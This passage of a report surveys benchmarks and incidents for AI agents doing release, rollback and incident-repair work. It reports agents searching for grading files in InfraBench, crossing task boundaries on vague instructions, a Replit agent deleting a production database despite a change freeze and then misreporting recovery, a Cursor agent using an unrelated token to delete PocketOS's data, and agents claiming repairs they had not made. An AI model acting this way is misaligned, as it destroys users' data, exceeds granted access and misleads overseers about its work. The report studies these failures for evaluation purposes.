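A benchmark could still grade how an agent behaves when a task needs approval. The evaluator could assign a task that requires sign-off but give the agent permissions that let it proceed without it, roughly the situation the Financial Times described at Amazon, and then check whether the agent waited. The evaluator could also compare the agent's summary for the approver with the actual change, since a head of finance who doesn't read code depends on an accurate summary.

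### The case for automating approval

People who want to automate approval can fairly argue that most of it is routine. The head of finance does not need to approve a corrected typo, and someone who approves two hundred changes a week delays them and puts a name on the record but adds little judgment. DORA warns against putting all changes through the same process, because people then have too little attention for the risky ones. Several practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample recommend tiers, with automated checks for routine changes and human approval only for important ones. Agarwal and colleagues expect tiers to shorten waiting times and a rule that sends every change to a person to lengthen them, but they have not tested either claim.

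*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) also proposes giving agents much of the reviewing work while keeping people at the main decision points. It cites a study in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase. If that still holds for current models, automated review would do the easy part of the work and leave people the part that needs the most attention.

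The tiers also depend on somebody sorting the changes correctly, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. Adding a single character to the code can raise the largest refund allowed without a second signature from 200 euros to 2,000. An evaluator could test how well an agent sorts changes, without simulating anyone, by giving it a company's past changes and asking which ones needed a person's approval. The evaluator could then compare the answers with the company's incident records, although those would miss risky changes that happened to go well.

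Automating the routine tier moves the human decision earlier. The head of finance would approve the rule that lets small changes to the refund function through, rather than each change, and would be accountable if the raised limit went live unnoticed.

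## Can agents release a change safely and undo it?

Once the head of finance has approved the refund function, somebody has to deploy it to the live shop and be ready to roll it back. Two benchmarks from 2026, InfraBench and UnderSpecBench, cover parts of this work. Agents tested on them often complete the main operation but leave other parts of the job unfinished, and they often change the wrong thing when an instruction is vague. Neither benchmark shows how often an agent can withdraw a bad release without losing data.

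### Releasing a change in stages

A careful release often starts on a single machine. According to Graphite, a company that sells code-review tools, Amazon's deployment system monitors that first machine and, if its measurements get worse, automatically stops the release and restores the old version. If they stay normal, the release spreads in waves. *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes replacing at most 33% of the machines at a time so that the others can handle the load.

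In a blue/green deployment, the team instead builds a complete second copy of the system with the new version and moves the traffic to it. To undo the release, the team moves the traffic back. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* notes that this costs more because two full systems run at once, but that undoing a gradual replacement requires setting up the old version again. The guide also explains how the deployment system can run tests or query the monitoring system before customers reach the new version, and roll back automatically if any check fails.

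A feature switch is a setting that turns part of a running program on or off. The shop could install the refund code on every server with the switch off, then turn it on for 1% of orders. If something goes wrong, an engineer can turn the switch off in seconds and leave the rest of the release in place.

As Brooker (2022) points out, releasing in stages doesn't make a fault less likely. It limits how many customers the fault reaches, and only if the team looks for trouble and waits long enough between stages. The necessary wait can be surprisingly long. If a fault affects a share p of refunds, the chance of seeing it at least once in n refunds is

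chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the shop pays one in every 200 refunds twice. It would have to process about 600 refunds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one double payment. If the 1% stage handles ten refunds a day, that takes two months. An agent that widens the release after one hour without visible problems has followed the procedure but has almost no evidence that the change is safe.

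### Why some changes cannot be undone

Rolling back a release or turning off a feature switch cannot reverse refunds already sent, and stored data can make a rollback fail. AWS engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri reports in an article on rollback safety that the most common obstacle to rolling back at Amazon is a change in the format that parts of a system use to store or exchange data. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version cannot read them after a rollback.

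Very small changes can have this effect. In one of Pokkunuri's examples, servers signal to each other every five seconds and close a connection when no signal arrives. A patch makes the new version signal every ten seconds instead. It changes only one number and looks harmless to a reviewer, but during a staged release the old servers would cut off the new ones.

Amazon avoids the problem by splitting such a change into two releases. The first lets every server read both formats but keeps writing the old one. The second starts writing the new one. The team can reverse either release separately, but once the second has written data in the new format, the team can't undo the first while that release is still in place. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days between the two, a wait Pokkunuri calls the bake period.

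### Renaming a database column while old and new code both run

Suppose the team wants to rename the `refund_total` column in the shop's orders table to `refunded_amount`. One database command could rename it, but every server still running the old code would then query a column that no longer exists. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* describes a slower method, in which both columns exist for a while and the database keeps their values identical.

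The table follows a 50-euro order through this method. It splits GitLab's final cleanup into two steps to show where the trouble starts.

| Step | What happens | Old column | New column | Effect of returning to the old code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team adds the new column, copies the existing values and sets the database to copy every later change across | 0 | 0 | No loss |
| 2 | The team installs the new code on some servers, and one of them refunds 10 euros | 10 | 10 | No loss |
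| 3 | The team installs the new code on all servers and waits | 10 | 10 | No loss |
| 4 | The team stops the copying, and a server refunds another 30 euros | 10 | 40 | The old code misses the 30-euro refund |
| 5 | The team deletes the old column | None | 40 | The old code fails |

Step 4 is the most dangerous because the old code would run without any error, whereas the failure at step 5 is obvious. At step 4, the old code would find 10 euros refunded and allow another 40, and the shop would have paid out 80 euros on a 50-euro order.

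The refunds still exist in the new column after step 5. The team can recreate the old column from it before restarting the old code, and GitLab has a command that reverses the cleanup. But an engineer in a hurry might instead restore last night's backup, which would bring back the old column but erase every order placed since then.

Removing a column altogether is worse, because no second copy exists. GitLab spreads the removal over three releases, since deleting a column "can't be rolled back easily". Its sample script for undoing the deletion recreates the column without its values. A grader that only checked whether the rollback command succeeded would give full marks even though the data was lost.

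### What agents leave unfinished

InfraBench mostly tests repairs, and it checks more than whether the service works again. Gao and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on the 12 tasks, three times each. Fable 5 in Claude Code did best, completing 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%) and averaging 89.2% with partial credit. Grok 4.5 in Cursor's command-line tool completed 27 perfectly. Each got at least one perfect result on ten of the tasks, but an agent working on a live system can't make three attempts from a fresh copy.

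Gao and colleagues also sorted the individual checks by what they test. The results below pool all 18 combinations.

| Type of check | What it tests | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The service works and its data is consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | The repair survives a restart or a fresh application of the settings | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | No stale settings or open incident records remain | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

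Gao and colleagues warn that the same attempts did not pass through these checks as successive stages. Each type of check comes from a different mix of tasks, so multiplying the three rates, which gives 29%, does not give the share of repairs that were complete.

The cleanup rate is the least certain because it comes from only two tasks. One reproduces an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its registered identity. The agents usually got the data flowing again, but they left the open-incident marker in place in 53 of 54 attempts. In the other task, involving a job scheduler, agents passed 188 of 432 cleanup checks. The scheduler task accounts for most of the total because it has eight cleanup checks per attempt, while the other task has one. If both tasks counted equally, the rate would be about 23%.

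A rollback could also leave security risks behind. An agent could restore the shop's old code but leave the refund function's payment key active, so anyone who found the key could still send money.

The only deployment task asks the agent to set up Ceph, a system that stores data across several machines. It had the lowest average score of the twelve tasks, about 34% with partial credit, and only Claude Opus 4.8 got a perfect score in all three attempts. The agent is installing a new system, though, so there are no existing users to protect and no old version to return to.

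A database task is more relevant to undoing mistakes. The agent has to recover data from the database's log of recent changes. If it opens the database before copying the log, the database may automatically discard the entries needed for recovery. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. Several also searched for the grading files during this task. Gao and colleagues disclosed this but did not adjust the scores, so some of the results may be too high.

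### What agents do with vague instructions

An agent can perform a rollback without a technical error and still roll back the wrong service. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of a request that leaves something out. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of operations tasks, each based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool.

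Each family has 32 versions of its instruction, which combine four levels of clarity about what the user wants, four levels of certainty about the target, and two levels of possible harm. That makes 2,208 instructions in all. Within each family, only the wording changes, not the system or the right action. For the shop, a clear instruction might be "Return the refund service in staging, our test copy, to release 41." A vague one might be "Undo the bad release" when two services have had bad releases.

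For each task, Ji and colleagues list what the agent should change and what it must leave alone. A program compares the files, commands and state of the services before and after the attempt. It records whether the agent took the intended action, whether it changed a wrong target, and whether it did more than necessary, such as restarting every service to fix one. A run counts as a safe success only if the agent took the intended action and did nothing else. Ji and colleagues use a model only to classify the agent's closing message when it did nothing, for example as a question or a refusal.

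| Harness and model | Runs in which the agent acted | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, runs with action | Asked the user, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
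| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, including those in which they only asked or stopped. The ranking depends on which runs are counted. DeepSeek-v4 was no more likely than the others to cross a boundary when it acted, but it crossed one in the largest share of all runs because it nearly always acted and almost never asked.

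An unclear target reduced safe successes the most. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the instruction named the target exactly, but only 8.6% were with the vaguest references. Agents acted almost as often on shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), despite the greater possible harm. Anyone who asks an agent for a rollback can therefore reduce the risk with little effort by naming the exact release and service.

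These rates don't measure how often accidents happen in real companies. Only a quarter of the instructions name the target fully, and Ji and colleagues switched off the prompts that would let a person stop a command. They also imitated services that were too heavy for the test containers, including kubectl, which controls Kubernetes clusters, and Helm, which installs and rolls back applications on them. The Anthropic and OpenAI models were small, and the companies' flagship models may well be more careful.

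Two of the task families are rollbacks, one of a release in staging and one of a service's configuration. Others ask the agent to send more traffic to a new version, pause copied traffic or remove a faulty server from the pool. Ji and colleagues publish results for groups of task families but not for single families, so the success rate for rollbacks alone is unknown. Across the eight families in the deployment and traffic group, agents did more than necessary in 59.8% of runs and succeeded safely in only 16.6%.

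The configuration rollback belongs to the infrastructure group, where the figures were 77.2% and 12.6%. The paper lists seven families for that group in one place and three in another, so its rates deserve less weight. Agents did better on tasks that change a single object. In the release pipeline group, which includes jobs such as deleting an expired build file, they did more than necessary in 16.0% of runs. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls. For instance, a traffic rule can affect services not named in the instruction.

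Even a perfect score on the two rollback families would not show that an agent can handle the column problem. The checks cover which release or configuration the agent restored and what else it changed, but Ji and colleagues describe no check of whether the restored version can read data written since.

### Two deleted databases

In two well-known accidents, an agent changed a company's live data during development work, not during a release, and the company needed to undo the changes.

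Replit is a platform where people build and host applications by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted the database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, the business-software community he founded. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles. The agent could reach it because the development and live versions of the application shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but the platform had no way to enforce it.

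The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data "manually", so the accounts differ on how he did it. The Stack quotes documentation, apparently Replit's from that time, in which a rollback also covered database changes, which fits Lemkin's version.

SaaStr also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, and Fortune repeats the agent's statement that it had panicked. The agent generated that statement when Lemkin questioned it, so it is poor evidence of why the agent ran the commands.

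Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback changes the database only if the user chooses that option, and the option covers only the development database. The production database has to be restored separately to an earlier moment. This makes a code rollback less likely to erase live orders by accident. But a user who wants to reverse both the code and the production database has to choose matching points in time, and the restored database will lack any orders placed after the chosen point.

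The second accident happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026, and PocketOS's founder, Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment when a login failed. The agent searched for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider. One command deleted the production database and the backups on the same storage volume.

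PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Customers arrived for cars that Saturday, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway did have another copy. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, his account for the company, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the data was restored within 30 minutes of the two making contact. The data had been missing from Friday afternoon until Sunday.

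The two companies still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that this option was not obvious when creating one. Both may be partly right, because Railway lists limits by workspace, project and environment but none by operation for an ordinary token. A token limited to the staging environment would presumably have protected the production database, even if it still allowed deletion.

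The command took effect immediately. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to cancel the same deletion, but this delay didn't apply to commands sent directly by a program. Railway has since extended it to those commands. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted after the recovery that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on their part in the accident.

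The data was recoverable in both cases, although at Replit the agent first said it was not, and at PocketOS the dashboard first gave the same impression. A grader that relied on an agent's account of a rollback could likewise wrongly conclude that the rollback had failed or that it had succeeded.

### What a rollback test would have to contain

Amazon already tests whether it can undo its releases, and a benchmark could adapt the method. Pokkunuri describes a test system with several servers and simulated traffic. The team installs the new version on about half of the servers, then on all of them, and then restores the old version in the same two steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every operation to run at least once. Amazon learned to use several servers and update them gradually after simpler tests missed faults that appeared only when two versions ran together.

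To test an agent, an evaluator would also have to include decisions that the agent can get wrong. For the refund function, the test might contain these parts:

| Part of the test | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Constant simulated refunds on several servers | Versions that fail when they run side by side |
| A fault that appears only after the new version has stored refunds | A rollback that loses or misreads those refunds |
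| Some harmless releases | An agent that rolls back everything to be safe |
| A release that has reached step 4 of the column change | An agent that returns to the old code without first copying the missing refunds |
| A second service with a similar name | A rollback of the wrong service |
| A restart and a soak period at the end | Temporary repairs and leftovers |

The grader could be an ordinary program. The traffic generator would keep its own list of every refund it requested, and the grader would compare that list with the shop's database and the imitation payment company's records. The attempt would fail if any refund was missing or duplicated, whatever the agent reported.

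InfraBench includes restarts and a search for leftovers, and UnderSpecBench includes easily confused targets and a simulated rollback. Neither requires an old version to read data that a newer one wrote. None of the nine benchmarks compared earlier grades rollback, except perhaps in individual Terminal-Bench tasks. A less prominent benchmark may already include all of these elements.

The shop could run a small version of this test on a copy of its own system. It would ask an agent to rename the refund column. Then, once at step 3 and once at step 4, it would report a fault and ask the agent to restore the old code. At step 3 the agent can simply do so, but at step 4 it first has to notice that the two columns no longer match and copy the missing 30 euros.

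## Can agents watch a running system and repair it?

A request to undo the refund release assumes that somebody has already noticed the double payments. For that to happen, a developer has to make the software record what it does, such as the number of refunds per order. Someone then has to notice that the count looks wrong, find the cause and repair it. An agent may do one of these jobs well and another badly, and most benchmarks grade only one or two of them.

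*Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the first job. DevOps-Gym's monitoring tasks mainly test the second. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) grades both diagnosis and repair, as does R2Act, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026). Incident-Arena grades only the repair. The table also includes ORCA-bench, by Gong and colleagues, based on Fu and colleagues' description.

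| Benchmark | Adding measurements | Noticing a fault | Finding the cause | Repairing it | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by Tao and colleagues | Graded | No | No | No | Code, then live applications |
| DevOps-Gym, monitoring tasks | No | Graded | Type of fault only | No | Live; faults show in 5–15 minutes |
| ORCA-bench | No | Graded | Graded | No | Recorded data |
| R2Act | No | No | Graded | Choice of action | Recorded data |
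| SREGym | No | No | Graded | Graded | Live; 30-minute limit |
| Incident-Arena | No | No | Not scored | Graded | Live; one-hour limit |

Every case in the last three benchmarks contains a fault, so an agent never has to decide whether anything is wrong.

### Does the code record its own faults?

Developers monitor running programs through logs, which record events, and metrics, which are numbers measured over time. Tao and colleagues took 1,223 pieces of code from 18 open-source and industrial projects, removed the lines that produce logs and metrics, and asked agents to write the code again with access to the rest of the project. They scored the results from 0 to 1, counting both missing and unnecessary lines as errors.

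Agents were better at choosing where to log than what to log. Without any hint about logging, GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 for placement and 0.36 for content. Explicitly asking for better logs raised the number of logging statements from 2.1 to 4.9 per piece of code, but the scores fell to 0.51 and 0.26. Providing examples from the same file raised the scores to 0.59 and 0.38. The content score compares an agent's wording with the original developer's, so a useful message worded differently loses points.

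A second experiment avoids this problem by testing whether the logs reveal real faults. Agents wrote complete applications from 200 descriptions. Tao and colleagues ran the applications on Kubernetes and injected 13 kinds of fault, such as a stopped database, a slow network or a wrong clock. They then searched the logs for evidence specific to each fault:

fault signal rate = faults with specific evidence in the logs ÷ faults injected

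| Model (July 2026) | Applications that ran | Rate, all applications | Rate, applications that ran | Rate with written guidance, all applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 151 of 200 | 4.95% | 6.56% | 13.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 of 200 | 6.32% | 8.28% | 7.31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 of 200 | 13.99% | 20.62% | 16.53% |

The applications wrote plenty of logs, but most entries described routine requests. The guidance in the last column came from about 200 code changes that experienced engineers made while dealing with production failures. It helped GPT-5.5 considerably and the other two models only a little.

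Faults that naturally cause an error message were the easiest to see in the logs. Across the three models, 27% of failures in a service that the application depended on were visible there, but only 1.3% of clock errors and 1.4% of overloaded processors were. Some of the missing log entries may not matter, since an application that copes with a busy processor may have nothing to report. The rate also ignores metrics, so a fault that shows up clearly on a graph but not in the logs counts as missed. Tao and colleagues give no comparable rate for applications written by people, so these figures don't show that agents are worse than human developers at making faults visible in logs.

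The shop's double refund belongs with the quiet faults, because it produces no error message.

### Watching for a fault that may not exist

DevOps-Gym gives an early picture, based on models from 2025. In its monitoring tasks, the agent cannot read the application's code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did best, naming the right fault in 20.56% of tasks, or seven of 34. The same model scored 14.7% in another harness, OpenHands, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero. The best score is barely distinguishable from guessing, because the instructions define five types of fault and an agent that picked one at random could expect to be right in up to about seven tasks.

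Tang and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why the agents failed. In 37% of the failures, the agent used a one-time command such as `top`, which lists running processes and the memory each one uses. A single reading cannot reveal a memory leak, because a leak shows up as memory use that keeps growing. In another 26%, the agent answered without finishing its checks, or without monitoring at all. In a further 26%, it collected the right numbers but misread or ignored them. In the remaining 11%, the agent took repeated readings, but only every 10 to 60 seconds, and missed short bursts of processor use.

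These problems also affected the 14 end-to-end tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini each tried all 14, and neither completed any.

| Stage | Passed, of 28 attempts |
|---|---|
| Repair the build | 19 |
| Name the fault in the running program | 8 |
| Correct the code | 4 |
| Write a test for the correction | 3 |
| All four stages | 0 |

In one attempt to repair MinIO, a storage server, Claude Sonnet 4 failed only the monitoring stage. It named the wrong fault but still corrected the actual one, a processor fault, and wrote a working test. Tang and colleagues explain that different performance faults can look similar in the code, so an agent sometimes repairs the right lines by coincidence.

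Current models may do much better, but newer results are scarce. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted DevOps-Gym to Harbor, a shared framework for running benchmarks, and verified the adaptation. But they left DevOps-Gym out of their evaluation of eight models on 54 benchmarks because of the computing it required.

An agent that watches a system also has to avoid raising alarms when nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent checks the shop every hour, or 720 times a month, and five of those checks happen during a real fault. If the agent raises a false alarm at 5% of the healthy checks, the engineer on call gets about 36 false alarms and at most five real alarms. Engineers who get that many false alarms tend to stop reading alarms carefully.

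DevOps-Gym includes some healthy systems, and Tang and colleagues report that agents often mistook normal variation for a fault, but they give no separate rate for this error. ORCA-bench would be the better source for that rate, since Fu and colleagues include 195 control tasks without a fault alongside 884 with one. They report that the weakest model tested gave an implausible cause in 40% of its reports, but this figure covers reports in general, so it is not the false alarm rate on healthy systems.

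### From a diagnosis to a repair

SREGym has no healthy systems, but it tests whether harmless events distract an agent. For each problem, the agent first submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the system. A model grades the diagnosis using nine yes/no questions, and its verdicts agreed with a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. SREGym grades the repair by the state of the system, including the share of user requests that succeed.

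Clark and colleagues ran every problem with and without noise, meaning brief disturbances that go away by themselves, such as an unrelated component that crashes and restarts. Each cell shows the figure without noise first, then the figure with noise.

| Agent and model (spring 2026) | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
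| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Injected noise made diagnosis worse for every agent, because the agents tended to settle on the first oddity they found. They also did this without noise. In one problem, the front end of a web shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus, an agent built for operations work, nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed another component's low memory limit, while Claude Code blamed the system that records request traces.

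The agents also struggled with faults below the application. When Clark and colleagues made a disk return intermittent read errors, none of the nine runs without noise identified the mechanism. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application, and none suggested checking the disk.

A correct diagnosis makes a successful repair more likely but does not guarantee it. Agents repaired the system in 68–89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22–62% of runs with a wrong one. Some agents with a wrong diagnosis succeeded by applying a standard remedy for a familiar symptom, without understanding the cause. Others saw that the problem persisted and tried something else. Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Some successes may have been temporary. Fu and colleagues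 point out that SREGym's description mentions no waiting period or restart before the final check.

R2Act isolates the choice of repair action. Qi and colleagues injected faults into six services of Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop, and recorded 302 incidents. For each incident, a model receives the logs and measurements, identifies the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposes one action on one target. The action counts as valid if it is on the incident's list of acceptable repairs.

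In one type of incident, the shop's cart service can no longer use DNS to translate the name of a service it needs into a network address. A model may diagnose this correctly and still propose restarting the cart service, but the new copy would have the same broken DNS lookup. The valid action is to repair the lookup.

The best-performing model, a GLM model using retrieval (a search that adds relevant material to the prompt), identified the right service in 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid action in only 60.3%. Even when the models with retrieval identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, they chose an invalid action in 39.5–62.0% of cases.

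These error rates depend on how complete the lists are. Qi and colleagues also tested a simple fixed rule that received the correct diagnosis every time, and only 59.9% of its actions were valid, about the same as the best model. This suggests that a valid plan often needs details missing from the diagnosis, such as which traffic rule to restore. When they checked a Qwen model's 302 plans on the live application, 146 were on the lists and restored the service. This is evidence that the plans on the lists work, but it doesn't show that every rejected plan would have failed.

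Clark and colleagues also object to benchmarks of this type because tools such as Chaos Mesh, which Qi and colleagues used, produce symptoms such as dropped network packets, and the only real repair is to switch the tool off. In SREGym, the injected fault is usually a defect that the agent can correct, such as a wrong port number. R2Act is therefore better evidence about whether models match actions to faults than about whether they can repair a system. Models in R2Act also answer only once, whereas an agent in SREGym can see that a restart has failed and try again. A second attempt is realistic, but a wrong first action in a live shop can cause further damage.

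### A correct repair that still fails

Incident-Arena (October 2026) tests repairs most thoroughly. Its 20 tasks use Saleor, an online-shop system; ERPNext, which companies use for accounts and stock; and a workplace chat service that Fu and colleagues built. They ran ten models three times on each task at every available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

An attempt succeeds only if it passes two gates. The outcome gate checks response times, errors and the share of requests that succeed while simulated users keep working. The safety gate checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed, that protected data are intact, and that the repair still holds after the grading program restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. Before using a task, Fu and colleagues confirmed that a scripted reference repair passed both gates and that doing nothing failed.

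The evaluators stop the agent when it reports that it has finished or runs out of time, and wait for the next full cycle of simulated traffic. The outcome gate then takes its measurements during a 180-second soak period, when the agent can't intervene.

The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning effort, had a pass rate of 64.3% according to the paper's summary, although other parts give 65% and 60%. The pass rate across all models was about 38%. In 1,236 attempts, the agent passed one gate but failed the other, so removing either gate would have raised the overall pass rate to at least 46%.

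Fu and colleagues then compared each agent's actions with the reference repair. (Their totals for successful attempts differ slightly between parts of the paper, so the counts below are approximate.)

| What the agent did | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the whole reference repair | 1,638 | 966 (59%) |
| Applied part of it or none | 1,329 | 73 (5.5%) |

The first row covers 672 attempts in which the agent took every action in the reference repair and still failed. Of these, 340 failed only the outcome gate, meaning that the repair was correct but the service had not recovered. In some cases the repair needed more time, for example because a queue was still emptying. More often, the original fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent had not cleared. At the shop, an agent might correct the code that sends refunds twice but leave 500 duplicate requests in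 the payment queue, and the shop would still pay them.

In nearly all the other failures in this group (329 attempts), the agent broke a safety rule. In 145 of them, it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38, it set the number of database connections correctly and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

Agents that reported success soon after their last correct action passed more often than those that took longer. Those that finished within two minutes passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap, because on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that finished within two minutes did better than those that took at least five. Agents that made further changes after a complete repair passed 53% of the time, compared with 70% for those that made none. Extra time helps if the agent uses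 it to check the service under load and repair damage, but many agents apparently used it to change settings that were already right. The comparison can't prove that the extra changes caused the failures, because agents that are already struggling may also be more likely to keep working.

Agents had more trouble recognising partial repairs. On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, agents applied only part of the repair in 595 attempts, and in 549 of those reported that they were done. If two faults slow down the same page, fixing one may speed it up enough that the repair looks complete.

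Fu and colleagues also tested how far to trust an agent's own report. They altered one task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had relied on a single test that happened to succeed in the second before the fault returned, the same one-reading mistake seen in DevOps-Gym. The outcome gate rejected all 11 attempts.

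Greater reasoning effort made little difference to the pass rate. For the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a gain that could be due to chance. The average cost per attempt rose from $1.46 to $3.38.

With only 20 tasks, 13 of them in the same chat application, these results are weak evidence for the exact order of the models. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% across its effort settings and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%, but their 95% intervals largely overlap. Individual tasks can reverse the order. On one task where message sending becomes very slow and storage then slows down too, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15 attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed none. On another, with a misleading storage problem, GPT-6 Astra passed 14 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed four.

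An average pass rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Fu and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra would succeed five times in a row on a typical task only 33% of the time. For a team that has the same kind of incident every few weeks, consistency may matter more than the average pass rate.

### Faults that take weeks

A soak period can catch only what happens while it lasts. If a fault returns at regular intervals and the soak period starts at a random moment,

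chance of seeing the fault return = length of soak period ÷ time between returns

as long as the soak period is the shorter of the two. A period of 180 seconds will catch a fault that returns every minute. It has a 5% chance of catching one that returns every hour, and a 0.2% chance for one that returns once a day. Fu and colleagues get around this by restarting the service or triggering the fault again, and InfraBench also tests repairs after a restart. The method works well for known triggers, but an evaluator can't trigger a fault that nobody has thought of.

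The problem is worse for faults that develop slowly. Suppose one of the shop's servers has 4,000 megabytes of free memory and leaks 8 megabytes an hour. It will run out after 500 hours, or about three weeks. For it to run out in ten minutes, as a DevOps-Gym task would require, it would have to leak 400 megabytes a minute. Two readings taken a minute apart would reveal that leak. The slow leak adds only 1.3 megabytes in ten minutes, which would be indistinguishable from normal variation in memory use. The faster task tests whether an agent can recognize a leak, but not whether it can detect a faint trend.

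Other slow faults need different shortcuts. A security certificate, which proves a server's identity, expires on a fixed date, after which connections that depend on it fail. A machine-learning model that flags suspicious refunds may get worse over months as customers' habits change. None of the benchmarks in this section tests either fault over the time it naturally takes to develop, but an evaluator could shorten that time for both, and for the previous fault.

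| Slow fault | Possible shortcut | What the test would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | Start from a copy of a server that has leaked for weeks | The chance to notice the leak early |
| Expiring certificate | Set the test system's clock forward | Realistic links to outside services that keep the true time |
| Changing customer data | Replay a year of orders in an hour | Customers' reactions to what the agent changes |

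Recordings make it easy to test agents on long periods. An evaluator could give an agent six weeks of stored measurements and ask on which day it would have raised an alarm. But a recording doesn't react to the agent's actions, and Clark and colleagues argue that this removes the skills a test should measure, such as trying something and watching how the system reacts. Their objection is strong for repairs but weaker for noticing trends, since people also spot slow leaks by looking at graphs of past measurements. A benchmark could supply weeks of recorded history and then let the agent work on a live system in the matching state. The evaluator would have to make sure that the history and the live system agreed, which would add to the work of building each task.

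Speeding up time would still not show whether an agent can keep watching a system. Tang and colleagues found that a long stream of readings filled up the agents' working memory, and that agents often stopped looking at the live system while they analysed earlier readings. A company can avoid much of this by having an ordinary program take the measurements and start the agent only when a number crosses a limit. Somebody then has to choose the numbers and the limits, which is again the first job, deciding what to record.

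The shop could test an agent on this by giving it measurements from past months, one day at a time, and asking each day whether anything needed attention. The measurements would cover the weeks before known incidents and plenty of quiet weeks. The shop could then see how many days before or after the staff the agent noticed each fault, and how often it raised a false alarm.

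## Do better scores show up in delivered software?

A buyer who reads that a new model scores ten points higher usually wants to know whether their team will deliver more software with it. Benchmarks can't show this, and ordinary work records seldom can either, because the people who try a new model first differ from those who wait. In June 2026, a government order accidentally removed part of this problem.

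### Nineteen days without Fable 5

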